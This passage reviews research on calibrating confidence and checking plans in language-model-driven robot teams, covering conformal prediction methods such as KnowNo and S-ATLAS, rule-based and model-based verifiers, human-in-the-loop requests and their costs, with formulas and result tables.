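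Before training, the model's confidence averaged 47.5%, although only 5.7% of its steps belonged to successful attempts. Training with four versions of the score reduced its calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this gain came from learning that success is rare. A model that always stated 5.7% would have almost no calibration error, but its confidence would not distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

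A more useful measure is how often the agent succeeds when it is most confident. Among the most confident tenth of early steps, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. Hathidara found that the model had become better at recognising which tasks it would fail. In ALFWorld it did not become measurably better at telling a failing attempt from a successful attempt at the same task, though it improved somewhat in TextWorld, a second text environment. This kind of confidence would help a robot decide whether to accept a job, but it would be less help in noticing a mistake during the job, such as putting a knife in the wrong cabinet.

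*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) tries to address the second problem by estimating confidence from the whole run, including how the model's uncertainty changes from step to step, instead of from its latest statement.

### Combining the confidence of separate steps

Even perfectly calibrated confidence at every step does not give the right confidence for the whole task. In an example from Lin and colleagues, one coin flip decides both steps of a task. Each step has a 50% chance of success, and multiplying the two gives 25%. But if both steps need heads, the task succeeds half the time, and if the first needs heads and the second needs tails, it never succeeds.

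The correct product uses the chance that each step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did:

$$P(\text{all } T \text{ steps succeed})=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(\text{step } t \text{ succeeds} \mid \text{steps } 1,\dots,t-1 \text{ succeeded}).$$

In the household runs, multiplying Qwen's per-step success rates over 20 steps gave a 49% chance of no errors, but 62% of runs reached step 20 without one. The formula $(1-p)^T$ was too pessimistic here because the errors were concentrated in the same runs, a single-agent version of the correlated errors discussed earlier.

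Multiplying the model's stated confidences is riskier because overconfidence compounds. In a separate test with chains of four questions, calibration error rose from 0.16–0.20 for single answers to 0.36–0.53 for whole chains. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, compounded overconfidence had about ten times the effect of the correlation.

Agents also have to tell each other how uncertain they are. In *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), each agent sends the next one its answer and the probability that the answer is correct. The receiving agent uses this probability automatically, without a person checking it, so a sender that is always overconfident will bias every decision that depends on its reports.

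### How KnowNo decides when to ask

Conformal prediction leaves the model's scores uncalibrated and uses past examples to work out how low the score of a correct option can fall. Ren and colleagues built a system called KnowNo on this idea.

1. The planner reads the scene description and the order and writes four candidate actions. Software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the list.
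2. The planner receives the list as a multiple-choice question. The software reads the probability that the model gives to each letter and uses it as the score of that option. Single letters make the scores comparable, whereas the probability of a whole sentence depends on its length.
3. Before the robot starts work, the designers collect calibration examples, which are scenes and orders with a known correct option. In one, an apple has gone rotten and belongs in the compost bin.
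4. The scores of the correct options in these examples set a threshold.
5. In a new scene, every option that meets the threshold goes into the prediction set.
6. If the set contains one action, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

For calibration example $i$, let $\hat f(x_i)_{y_i}$ be the score that the model gave to the correct option. The nonconformity score measures how far the model was from full confidence in it:

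$$\kappa_i = 1-\hat f(x_i)_{y_i}.$$

If the model gave the compost bin 0.56, the example has a nonconformity score of 0.44. With $N$ examples and a permitted error rate of $\epsilon$, the cut-off $\hat q$ is the nonconformity score in position

$$k=\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon)\rceil$$

when the scores are in order from smallest to largest. The prediction set for a new scene $x$ is then

$$C(x)=\{y : \hat f(x)_y \ge 1-\hat q\}.$$

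With 99 calibration examples and an error rate of 10%, $k = 100 \times 0.9 = 90$, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.79, every option with a model score of at least 0.21 stays in the set. In the microwave example, the plastic bowl (0.44) and the metal bowl (0.41) stay, while two options that involve rubbish bins (0.08 and 0.03) drop out. Because two actions remain, the robot asks which bowl the user means.

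The guarantee follows from counting. If the new task is of the same kind as the 99 examples, the nonconformity score of its correct option is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It has a 90% chance of falling in the first 90 places, in which case the correct option is in the set. This holds even if the model's scores are inaccurate. A poor model gives many correct options low scores, which raises the cut-off, enlarges the sets and leads to more questions.

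### One threshold for a whole task

A 90% guarantee for each step would be of little use over a long task, because the errors accumulate. The steps also depend on one another, so they do not satisfy the counting argument. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole task as one example. Its score is the lowest score that the model gave to a correct action at any step:

$$\hat f(x)_y=\min_{t}\hat f(x^t)_{y^t}.$$

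If a task has three steps and the correct actions score 0.70, 0.30 and 0.60, the task's score is the lowest of these, 0.30, and its nonconformity score is 0.70. The designers find the cut-off from these task scores as before, and the robot applies it at every step. If the lowest-scoring correct action meets the cut-off, the others do too. The probability that the correct action is in the set at every step is therefore at least $1-\epsilon$.

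This leads to more questions on longer tasks, because each additional step is another chance for a low score, which lowers the threshold and adds more options to every set.

### KnowNo's results

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo in two main sets of physical trials. In one, a robot arm sorted toy food by a simulated user's likes and dislikes, only some of which the planner knew. In the other, a mobile robot in an office kitchen carried out orders, many of which were ambiguous. The planner was PaLM-2L, an older Google model.

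The main comparison was with Simple Set, which adds options from most to least likely until their total probability passes a threshold. The researchers tuned that threshold so that both methods produced correct plans equally often, which allowed a fair comparison of how often each asked for help. A third method always acted on the highest-scoring option.

| Trials and target | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Requests for help |
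|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food, 75% | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food, 75% | No help | 41% | 38% | None |
| Kitchen, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, 85% | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, 85% | No help | 62% | 51% | None |

Asking for help roughly doubled the success rate in the sorting task, and KnowNo reached that rate with fewer questions than Simple Set. But KnowNo still asked at least one question in 92% of the sorting trials. When preferences are hidden, a robot has little choice but to ask, because it can't work out by reasoning alone whether someone likes peanut butter, for example.

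With the kitchen orders, a weaker model also left more work to the human helper. When GPT-3.5 replaced PaLM-2L in a test without the physical robot, it favoured the later letters in the list regardless of what they stood for. The share of correct plans stayed at 87%, above the target, but requests for help rose from 67% to 86%.

### S-ATLAS, a version for robot teams

A central planner could apply the same method to a team by treating each combination of the robots' actions as one option, but the number of combinations grows too fast. With 28 possible decisions per robot, two robots have 784 combinations and three have almost 22,000. *Probabilistically Correct Language-Based Multi-Robot Planning Using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) avoids this problem with S-ATLAS, a system in which the robots decide one at a time.

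At each step, the first robot's planner receives a text with the task, the list of objects and all earlier decisions. It scores each of its 28 possible decisions, such as "go to the fridge", and forms a prediction set. If the set contains only one decision, the robot adds it to the text and passes the text to the next robot, which takes that decision into account. Once every robot has decided, the team moves on to the next step.

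The success rate applies to the team's whole mission. S-ATLAS treats the decisions of all the robots at all the steps as a single sequence, so a mission with three robots and ten steps has 30 decisions. The mission's score is the lowest score that any of the 30 correct decisions received, and the calibration missions give one cut-off that every robot uses. Separate guarantees would be weaker, because if each of three robots had its own 90% guarantee, the chance that all three were right could be as low as 70%.

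When a robot's set has several options, the robot can first ask its teammates to redo the step, choosing in a different order. In one simulated mission, the robots had to fetch a bottle of water from a closed fridge. The first robot's set contained both going to the bottle and going to the fridge. It randomly drew a new order in which the second robot chose first, and that robot's set contained only going to the fridge. If a set still has several options after a fixed number of new orders, a person chooses from it or stops the mission.

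Changing the order removed the uncertainty in two of the five missions that Wang and colleagues selected for this test. This is weak confirmation, because the robots run the same model and read nearly the same text. Reordering may also weaken the guarantee. The calibration assumes that the order of the robots is random, but the team keeps a new order because it produced small sets, which are more likely to leave out the correct decision.

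The main experiments allowed no reordering. They covered 110 simulated household missions with 1, 3, 10 or 15 robots, and the researchers checked the plans by hand. With GPT-3.5 as the planner, 94.59% of plans were correct at a target of 90%, and 96.57% at a target of 95%. The second result is close to the 96.8% that the theory predicts. With 30 calibration missions and a 95% target, the cut-off is the largest of the 30 scores, so the expected coverage is 30/31. The cut-off therefore depended on a single difficult mission, which is a thin basis for calibration.

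The robots asked for help with 4.44% of decisions at the 90% target and 8.1% at the 95% target. They asked more often with smaller models. At the 90% target, the rate was 8.9% with Llama-3-8b and 25% with Llama-2-7b.

An earlier version of the study, *Safe Task Planning for Language-Instructed Multi-Robot Systems using Conformal Prediction* (2024), compares its method with a central planner that scores every combination of actions. The comparison used two robots and 20 missions.

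| Planner model | Target | Help rate, S-ATLAS | Help rate, central planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 80% | 16% | 62% |
| Llama-2-7b | 90% | 29% | 88% |
| Llama-3-8b | 80% | 1.4% | 13.4% |
| Llama-3-8b | 90% | 8% | 30% |

These rates somewhat favor S-ATLAS if they are shares of decisions, as in the main experiments, because S-ATLAS makes two decisions per step, one for each robot, and the central planner makes one. But even if the two robots never asked for help in the same step, S-ATLAS would need it in at most 16% of steps with Llama-3-8b at the 90% target, about half the central planner's rate. S-ATLAS also planned a mission in three or four minutes, while the central planner took 23 or 24.

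### What the guarantee covers

A guarantee of 90% is an average over all tasks, including those where a person supplied the answer. Suppose a robot asks for help with 50 of 100 tasks and gets all of them right, but acts alone on the other 50 and gets 10 wrong. It has met its 90% target, but only 80% of its unaided decisions were correct. A user who sees the robot act without asking may assume that the 90% applies to that action.

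Errors can also be concentrated in one kind of order. In a KnowNo example, a user in a kitchen with two drawers said "Put the soda in the drawer." The prediction set contained only the top drawer, so the robot did not ask which one. The user did mean the top drawer, but nothing in the order favored it, and Ren and colleagues attribute the choice to a bias in the model. A household that keeps its drinks in the other drawer would get the wrong result every time, even though the average success rate across all households could still meet the target.

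The true coverage also depends on which calibration examples are drawn. With 99 examples and a target error rate of 10%, it averages 90% over many possible calibration sets, but for a single set it typically differs from that by about three percentage points. Ren and colleagues allow for this by using 400 examples and a slightly stricter cut-off, which gives a 99% chance that coverage with their set meets the promised rate.

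New tasks must also resemble the calibration tasks. In the KnowNo experiments, both came from the same generator of scenes and orders, so the results confirm that the method works when this condition holds but do not test what happens when it fails. Chakraborty and colleagues found that planners invent far more objects when the scene does not fit the task, so a threshold calibrated in well-equipped kitchens may be unreliable in a kitchen without a dishwasher. S-ATLAS excludes such cases by assuming that every mission is possible.

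The set can contain a correct action only if the list of candidates does. S-ATLAS meets this condition by scoring every permitted decision. KnowNo relies on the planner to write good candidates. Its fallback is the candidate "an option not listed here", which leaves a person to supply the action. Relying on the planner works less well as teams grow. Wang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write four joint actions for a team at each step. The list contained a valid one in 95% of steps with one robot, 85% with two, 48% with three and 20% with ten. Longer lists hardly helped, and with three robots, ten candidates did no better than four.

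Finally, the guarantee applies to plans, and both studies assume that the robots carry them out successfully. In KnowNo's kitchen trials, 87% of plans were correct, which met the 85% target, but the robot completed only 76% of tasks. Both studies also assume that the scene description is accurate, so the guarantee does not cover perception errors.

### How the loop can break the guarantee

Conformal prediction assumes that the calibration tasks and the new task are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. In a closed loop, the robots' own actions can break this assumption. All the earlier actions in every calibration sequence were correct, so after a wrong action the planner's input contains a history unlike any in the calibration set.

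The bound holds even when the planner makes mistakes. Ren and colleagues' proof divides each step into cases. If the correct action is in the set, the robot either takes it or gets it from the person, and the history stays correct. If the correct action is missing, the task may fail, but the error rate $\epsilon$ already allows for that. However, the guarantee covers only the part of a run before the first mistake. It gives no probability that the robot will recover afterward, and recovery is the main benefit of a closed loop.

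Other events can make a run differ from the calibration examples even while the set still contains the correct action. Suppose a knife slips out of the gripper and the software reports "pick succeeded". The planner might then score "go to the drawer" at 0.90 and "check the gripper" at 0.05. Only the first option passes a threshold of 0.21, so the robot drives to the drawer with an empty gripper and doesn't ask for help. In a team, a teammate's false completion report could have the same effect, because the calibration histories contain only correct decisions.

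This problem did not arise in the S-ATLAS experiments because S-ATLAS writes the whole plan before any robot moves. For homes that change, the earlier version of the study proposes that the team carry out each joint action as soon as it is planned and update the object list from its sensors. Wang and colleagues leave the guarantee for that case to future work.

Later research offers several partial solutions. One is robust conformal prediction, which Wang and colleagues mention but do not test. It keeps the guarantee for every distribution of tasks within a fixed distance of the calibration distribution. The designer must choose that distance without knowing how far the robots' errors will take them from the calibration distribution, and a larger distance generally means larger prediction sets and more questions. *ENCP* (2026) uses normalization by episode to adapt conformal prediction to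 robots that follow directions through a building.

Another reply is to apply the method to judgements that do not depend on history. *CommCP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to filter messages between robots exploring a simulated home. When one robot is looking for an object, a teammate's model judges whether anything in its current view is that object or a good clue to its location. The teammate sends a message only if the judgement passes a threshold, so when uncertain it stays silent instead of asking a question. The study reports more successful searches and faster exploration than its baselines.

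Zhang and colleagues argue that these judgements are independent because each uses only the current view. This removes the planner's history from the prompt, but the robot's earlier moves still determine what it sees, and messages from teammates influence those moves. The published threshold rule also does not support the stated 95% guarantee. It keeps only options that score above the 95th percentile of the model's scores in the calibration data. Taken literally, this would exclude most correct options, whereas the guarantee requires keeping 95% of them. The filter may still improve communication.

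Hathidara's training addresses the mismatch more directly because the agent learns from the histories its own actions produce, including failed attempts. But the resulting confidence has no guarantee, and the most confident forecasts were still too high.

### The cost to the person who answers

Low help rates can still mean many interruptions. Suppose 15 robots each make ten decisions per mission. With a 90% target, S-ATLAS's help rate of 4.44% would mean about seven questions per mission. Raising the target to 95% would increase the rate to 8.1%, or about 12 questions, nearly doubling the person's work. Because the robots decide in turn, an unanswered question also delays every robot later in the order.

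Both studies count requests for help, but a count is a poor measure of how long a person needs to understand each request. A person can choose between two bowls in a moment, but may have to read what ten other robots are doing before answering a question about the eleventh robot's next move. S-ATLAS at least identifies the uncertain robot, whereas a central planner would ask the person to compare joint actions for the whole team.

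Better planners ask for help less often, as the comparison of models showed. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the planner to produce smaller prediction sets and reports fewer requests for help than its baselines. Calibration still sets the threshold after training, so the training need not weaken the guarantee if the planner was not trained on the calibration tasks.

Both guarantees assume that the person always answers correctly. Any wrong answers add to the errors that the guarantees already permit. If a mission involves seven questions and the person has a 2% chance of answering each one wrongly, the chance of at least one wrong answer is 13%, so a team with a 90% guarantee could succeed as rarely as 77% of the time. A wrong answer also enters the history that the other planners read, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this can take the mission outside the calibrated distribution.

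Even a reasonable answer can cause this. When several actions are acceptable, both methods assume the person will pick the one with the highest model score, because the calibration sequences were built from those choices. If the person picks Sprite when Coke scored higher and both are acceptable, the later steps no longer match the sequences the guarantee is based on.

The person may also rely on the robot's false information. If the kitchen robot lists a dishwasher that does not exist and asks which rack the knives should go in, someone in another room may choose a rack. Approving a whole plan in advance carries the same risk. To catch the error, the person has to see the kitchen or already know what is in it.

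## Trials of checks between the plan and the robots

Software can compare a plan with the robots' recorded positions, battery levels and reservations before any of them moves. Researchers have also had a second model or a person check the plan. Any of these checkers can miss a bad plan or reject a good one, and the scene may change during the check.

### Checks on predicted motion

Two routes can each be sensible and still bring two robots to the same corner at the same moment. Khatana, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Mediated Multi-LLM Coordination for Multi-Robot Path Planning*, built a system that looks for such conflicts between robots with separate planners. The planners do not negotiate in words. Instead, the system works in rounds:

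1. Each planner receives its own robot's start, targets and map, and writes a list of places to visit in order.
2. Conventional path-planning software joins these places into a route and predicts where the robot will be at each moment.
3. The verifier calculates the distance between the robots throughout their routes.
4. If two robots would come too close, the verifier sends one planner the place and time of the conflict, the name of the other robot and the smallest predicted distance.
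5. That planner writes a new plan, while the other robot keeps its old one. The rounds continue until the verifier predicts no conflict.

If $\xi_i(t)$ is the predicted position of robot $i$ at time $t$, the plans pass when

$$\|\xi_i(t)-\xi_j(t)\| \ge d_{\min}$$

for every pair of robots at every moment. Two robots form one pair, but 20 robots form 190.

Khatana and colleagues ran their main trials in CARLA, a driving simulator. Two vehicles shared a road network, and each had to visit 2, 5 or 9 targets in any order and return to its start. A trial failed if a vehicle missed a target or if the two came within 7 metres of each other. Success was harder with more targets, because longer routes gave the vehicles more chances to meet. A central planner planned faster than two separate planners when there were few targets, but the gap narrowed as targets were added. The published time for separate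 planners is the average of the two, so their combined computing time was twice the published figure.

The planners' errors also depended on how the map was described. Planners given raw coordinates sometimes found shorter routes, but they were more likely to write invalid waypoints, including some off the map. Planners given a list of each place's neighbours consistently wrote routes that followed the roads, which prevented errors that the verifier would otherwise have had to catch.

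The trials do not show how many collisions the verifier prevented, because Khatana and colleagues did not also run the separate planners without it. The verifier's test also assumes that robots keep to their predicted schedule. A vehicle that travels at 10 metres per second and runs one second late is 10 metres from its predicted position, which is more than the safety margin. The physical flights used only one small drone, so they did not test this assumption for a team. That drone strayed from its planned path because of tracking errors and outside disturbances. The tests with two drones were simulated.

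*Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025) describes robots that take apart electric-car batteries. Its verifier checks the format of the plan, the order of the steps and the consistency of the data, but because it reads only the plan, it can't detect when an arm is unable to reach a part.

*Verify2Act* (2026) replaces the geometric calculation with a learned model that predicts the result of a plan. In a test with a small robot arm and four coloured blocks, the model ranked the correct plan first in 96.5% of cases. It would probably do less well at deciding whether a single plan is good enough to carry out, which is harder than ranking several.

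### Fixed rules

Many bad plans break a rule that a program can check without predicting how the robots will move. For example, a plan may send a robot to a workstation that another robot has reserved. *Verification-Gated Agentic Mission-State Governance for Intelligent Industrial Multi-Robot Systems* (Tang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for factories and building sites in which a proposal takes effect only after it passes a fixed set of tests.

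The system keeps a shared record of the mission in two parts. One part lists the tasks and shows which depend on which. The other, the "blackboard", holds the robots' status, their commitments and the resources they have reserved. A language model, an optimization program or a simple rule of thumb may propose an assignment or a repair, but none of them can change the record directly. A proposal must pass six tests:

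- **Dependencies:** the tasks that must come first are complete.
- **Capabilities:** the assigned robots have the required abilities between them.
- **Energy:** each robot can travel to the task, do the work and keep a reserve.
- **Timing:** the task fits with the robots' existing commitments.
- **Resources:** nobody else has reserved the same tool or space for an overlapping period.
- **Boundaries:** the change leaves completed work, protected commitments and safety holds alone.

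The energy test, for instance, requires

$$E_{\text{travel}} + E_{\text{task}} + E_{\text{reserve}} \le E_{\text{remaining}}.$$

If a robot has 50 units of energy left but needs 20 for the journey, 25 for the work and 10 in reserve, the system rejects the assignment because the total is 55. When several proposals pass, the system chooses the one that needs the fewest resources and updates both parts of the record in one step. When none pass, the team makes no new commitment in that cycle.

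Tang and colleagues tested the system in simulation. On building-site missions with 12 robots and about 200 tasks, there was an average of 26.7 invalid commitments per run without the verifier and none with it. The standard deviation without the verifier was 51.4, so a few very bad runs probably account for much of the average. Task completion, after a penalty for violations, rose only from 90.2% without the verifier to 92.1% with it.

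The zero counts violations of the same kind of rules that the verifier enforces, which makes the result less impressive. Tang and colleagues also don't name a language model as the source of the proposals. The experiment therefore shows that the gate works as designed, but not how many of a language model's errors it would catch.

The boundary test also limits how much repairs disrupt existing work. After a breakdown or a blocked path, the system may change only the affected tasks and those closely tied to them. A version that replanned the whole mission disrupted existing work an average of 155 times per run.

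In *Physical Agentic AI*, Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) tested a language model and separated the effect of telling it the rules from the effect of enforcing them. In their simulation, a drone searches for a victim and a rover then drives to the position the drone reports. Of the 20 missions given to the planner, GPT-5.4-mini, 12 were normal and eight contained a fault that should have stopped the mission: an unavailable robot (four), a destination outside the permitted area (two) or a failure in the drone's search (two).

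| Version | Steps with a real skill and valid details | Invalid steps sent to a robot | Faults blocked | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner has no list of skills | 51% | 53% | 0 of 8 | 1.4 s |
| Planner has the list | 96% | 23% | 0 of 8 | 1.2 s |
| Planner has the list and the rules | 96% | 23% | 0 of 8 | 2.2 s |
| Same information, and software enforces the rules | 96% | 0% | 8 of 8 | 3.0 s |

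The list of skills removed most invented actions, but adding the rules to the prompt did not reduce the share of invalid steps that reached a robot. In the eight faulty missions without enforcement, six of the invalid steps made a robot move. One rover kept driving towards a destination outside the permitted area until the 300-second deadline.

The software blocked all eight faults and made no false rejections. However, the same researchers designed the faults and the rules, and with only eight faults the true catch rate could be as low as about 68%. A second test gives better evidence that enforcement caused the improvement. The researchers ran identical plans for a humanoid and a robot dog with and without enforcement, using simulated connections to the robots. The version without enforcement let through 9 invalid steps out of 35, while the version with enforcement let through none. The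 physical trials consisted of only two demonstrations.

The timing of the check also matters. In one fault, the drone found the victim but transmitted a corrupted position. Without enforcement, the planner estimated a position from the surrounding text and sent the rover there. The enforcing software reads the position directly from the drone's published data just before the rover leaves and blocks the journey if it finds no valid number. An earlier check could not have caught this error, because the position did not exist when the planner wrote the plan.

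### A second model

A program with fixed rules can't easily judge from an image whether a cup contains water. *A Closed-Loop Multi-Agent Framework for Robust Multi-Robot Manipulation* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a Verification Agent for such judgements. This agent is a vision-language model that checks images from before and after each action against the instruction. It checks results more than plans, and it can catch a false report of success before the next action depends on it.

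If an action fails but is still possible, the robot tries to correct it locally. If the robot cannot perform the action, for example because an object is out of reach, the agent reports this to the central planner, which can send another robot.

He and colleagues removed the agent and repeated six tasks on physical robots.

| Task | Robots | Successes with the agent | Successes without it |
|---|---|---|---|
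| Stack blocks | 1 | 14 of 20 | 6 of 10 |
| Tidy a table | 1 | 11 of 20 | 3 of 10 |
| Put an object in a drawer | 1 | 14 of 20 | 7 of 10 |
| Fetch a bowl and pour water | 2 | 11 of 20 | 3 of 10 |
| Fill a basket and shelve it | 2 | 12 of 20 | 7 of 10 |
| Prepare food | 3 | 10 of 20 | 3 of 10 |

Over all six tasks, the success rate was 60% with the agent and 48% without it. With so few trials, this difference could be due to chance. He and colleagues examined the 31 failures without the agent and attributed nine of them to its absence. If those nine runs had succeeded, the rate would have been 63%, close to the 60% achieved with the agent. The agent seems to help most in long tasks, where an unnoticed error can make all the later steps fail.

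In another test, people moved or removed objects while the robots worked. The agent identified 90% to 100% of the resulting failures, depending on the task, but the robots completed only 40% to 80% of the tasks. A robot cannot always repair a failure that the agent detects. Rebuilding a collapsed stack of blocks, for example, may take more skill than the robot has. In one shelving run, recovery failed because the object had moved out of the camera's view.

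A model can also revise an action before it takes effect. In *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI* (Kaushik, Tan and Yu, 2026), a team of agents manages a simulated wheat field for 241 days. Each day, a Decision Agent chooses whether to add water or one of three fertilizers, and how much. A Revision Agent then approves, raises or lowers the amount, and a program with fixed rules checks that the final action is valid.

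The Revision Agent cannot choose a different treatment or cancel one. If the Decision Agent orders water for a field that is already wet, the Revision Agent can at most reduce the dose to the smallest permitted amount. One published piece of feedback includes advice to it to "reject irrigation", which it cannot do.

In a new climate and soil, the system harvested 6,519 kilograms per hectare, compared with 110 for a controller trained by trial and error in a different climate. In the climate where it had trained, the controller did better, harvesting 5,976 kilograms per hectare against the system's 4,152. Kaushik and colleagues did not run their system without the Revision Agent or count its corrections, so none of these results shows whether the agent helped.

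Studies of text agents measure both kinds of error better. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a verifier checked completed customer-service tasks for a shop. It rejected 83 of 137 wrong results (61%) and 16 of 92 correct ones (17%). Because most results were wrong, 54 of the 130 it accepted (about 42%) were wrong too. In a smaller test with airline tasks, it again caught 61% of wrong results but rejected 7 of 17 correct ones.

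A stricter check usually passes less bad work but rejects more good work. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) compared a general check with checks that the planner wrote for each subtask. The general check rarely rejected good work but often passed bad work. The tailored checks generally passed less bad work, but they rejected more good work on some programming tasks. For a robot, a stricter check makes more sense before actions that cannot be undone.

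### A person

In *HMCF* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a central model gives each robot a task, and the robot's own model checks whether the robot can do it. A disagreement between the two models about a new assignment during a run triggers a request to a human supervisor. In the earlier method, the robot asked for help when a calibrated threshold left several options open.

Li and colleagues tested this on 50 simulated tasks in settings such as a house, a shop and an office. Each task needed at least three robots of different kinds, and each version of the system attempted it ten times. The supervisor could answer only once, with yes or no.

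| Version | Success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Robots' own checks and a person | 92.4% | 15.0 |
| Robots' own checks only | 88.2% | 17.0 |
| Neither | 76.6% | 24.2 |

The robots' own checks raised the success rate by 11.6 percentage points, and the person's answers raised it by another 4.2, or about 21 more successes in 500 runs. The number of steps fell even though each human answer counted as a step, presumably because a correct answer kept the robots from attempting something impossible.

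This is close to the best result a person could produce under these rules, because the supervisor was an expert who knew the simulated environment, could see the whole scene and always answered correctly. A tired operator who was also watching other robots would do worse. Li and colleagues did not measure how long the supervisor took. In a physical demonstration, which was not a measured trial, three robots searched a laboratory for apples and asked the supervisor for help when none of them could reach the fruit.

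### Fewer decisions for the model

Another approach is to give the language model fewer chances to be wrong. Mendoza, Tuck and colleagues call this partial delegation in *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2026). In their simulated mission, drones look for groups of people moving through the streets of a city where a fire is spreading, and robots escort them to safety.

The language model, Claude Sonnet 5.0, decides which drones to assign to a conventional search program. The program then chooses where those drones fly, sending them to important areas more often, and the model gives them no further orders. For the other robots, the model writes subtasks such as "escort" or "inspect". Software checks that each subtask uses a known action and a place that exists on the map, and returns rejected subtasks to the model with the reason. A separate optimization program then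 assigns subtasks to the ground robots to minimize their total time. The model therefore cannot invent a search route for a delegated drone or send two ground robots to do the same subtask.

When Mendoza and colleagues removed the search program and made the model plan the search itself, the share of people rescued fell from 98.1% to 93.1%. Each mission also took almost twice as many model calls (62 instead of 32) and about twice as many tokens. The difference in rescues was about two people per run, and each version had only five runs, so the evidence that the search program reduces computation is stronger than the evidence that it improves rescues.

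Delegation may have slowed rescues, which took an average of 102 simulation steps with the search program and 82 without it, a difference of about 34 minutes in simulated time. The averages cover only people who were rescued, so the higher one may include difficult cases that the version without the program never reached. The model may also have sent drones to help with escorts sooner when it controlled them all.

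The search program also compensated for the model's poor judgement about when to stop searching. In a reproduction of an earlier system, CoMuRoS, the model often stopped because every area had been seen once, although people were still appearing, and only 32.5% of them were rescued. Mendoza and colleagues' system tells the model how old its observations are. In one run with this information, the model kept its drones searching and found the last group. In a comparison run without it, the model released the drones for other work and never found that group.

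### What checking costs

Few of these studies measured everything needed to judge whether a check is worth its cost.

| System | What checks the plan or result | Errors caught or missed | False rejections | Added time or computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khatana and colleagues | Geometry | Not counted | Not counted | Not measured separately |
| Tang and colleagues | Rules | No invalid commitments, against 26.7 per run without checks | Not counted | About 16 of 18 seconds of computing per run |
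| Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues | Rules | 8 of 8 faults caught | None | About 0.8 seconds per plan |
| He and colleagues | A second model | 90% to 100% of failures caught after disturbances | Not reported | Not reported |
| Kaushik and colleagues | A second model, then rules | Not counted | Not counted | Probably a quarter of 964 model calls per run |
| Li and colleagues | Robots' models, then a person | Not counted | Not counted | Fewer steps, but human time not measured |
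| Mendoza and colleagues | Rules, with part of the work delegated | Not counted | Not counted | About half the model calls |

Each rule-based check is fast, but the number of checks can grow quickly. In tests by Tang and colleagues, total checking time rose from 16 seconds per run with 12 robots and about 210 tasks to 150 seconds with 20 robots and 330 tasks. The larger team had many more possible assignments to check at each decision. These times exclude sensing, motion planning and the robots' movements.

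Using more models can be even slower. In the battery study, planning took 5.6 seconds with one model and 32.7 seconds with six, and each added model improved accuracy less than the one before. The scene can change during the extra 27 seconds.

A strict output format can also reduce the share of acceptable plans. *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control* (Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues, 2026) compared fleet plans that several models wrote with and without a formal template restricting their output. The template raised one small model's share of acceptable plans from 70.0% to 77.7% but cut another's from 87.3% to 19.1%. The effect varied even between two installations of the same model, so designers need to test a template on the exact system they will use.

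### Plans that pass every check and pursue the wrong goal

Most checks test whether the robots can carry out a plan, not whether it does what the user wanted. Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues found that giving the planner better information can make this problem harder to detect. A user asked the robots to carry a red cube to a rooftop helipad, which was not among the places they could reach. Without a list of skills, the planner invented a skill. When given the list, it chose a real skill but kept the impossible destination. Checking the plan against the lists of valid skills and places would catch both errors. When the planner also had the list of places and the rules, it replaced the helipad with "dropoff", a real place that the user had not mentioned. The same check would miss this error because every name in the plan was valid.

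The researchers call this retrieval-induced substitution, and it resembles the case in which a planner turned on a shower because there was no washing machine. Their remedy is to compare the plan with the order, under a rule that the planner may not replace any place or object the user names. This rule caught the helipad error. It would be less useful for an order such as "put this somewhere safe", which names no place to compare.

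Tuzov and colleagues traced similar errors through a simulated fleet of 20 robots. They distinguish four properties of a plan: its format is valid, it matches the user's request, the robots have room to carry it out, and the intended events happen. A plan can have any one of these properties without the others.

In one session, an operator asked for a column, with the robots one behind another. The first plan was correct. When the operator repeated the request, the planner wrote positions for a line of robots side by side, 4.5 metres from end to end. The format check accepted the plan because it had the right fields and value types, and the robots formed the line. The geometric check then stopped the robots because the path planner found no route for the formation, not because the shape was wrong. In a more open space, the line might have passed that check.

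A check of the result can have the same weakness. In another run, conventional software, not the language model, reported "All agents arrived" while one of the requested robots was still at its starting point. The system had dropped that robot during replanning, and the arrival check covered only the remaining robots.

The same study records a delivery when a robot appears in the pickup zone and later in the drop-off zone, so an empty robot making the same trip would also count. All 18 runs in the main series passed this test, although two of them replaced runs that had failed before a software change.

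Tuzov and colleagues recommend that a system keep separate lists of the robots the user requested, those in the current plan, those it has skipped and those that have arrived. That way, a robot stays visible even if a later plan leaves it out. The system should also record every changed destination so that someone can compare the final action with the original order.

### Checks that repeat the planner's mistake

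Suppose the perception software labels the white cabinet in the kitchen as a dishwasher. A search of the object list finds a dishwasher, the path planner finds a clear route to it, and the rule check passes because the robot has an arm and enough energy. All of these checks rely on the same wrong label, so they are not independent. A person who approved the plan from another room would be relying on that label too.

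Tang and colleagues state this limitation explicitly, since their proof that approved changes respect the rules assumes that the shared record never makes the situation look better than it is. A false completion report breaks this assumption. The record then shows an unfinished task as complete, so the next task passes the dependency test. Similarly, the software in *Physical Agentic AI* blocked a position that was not a valid number but would have accepted a believable position in the wrong part of the permitted area.

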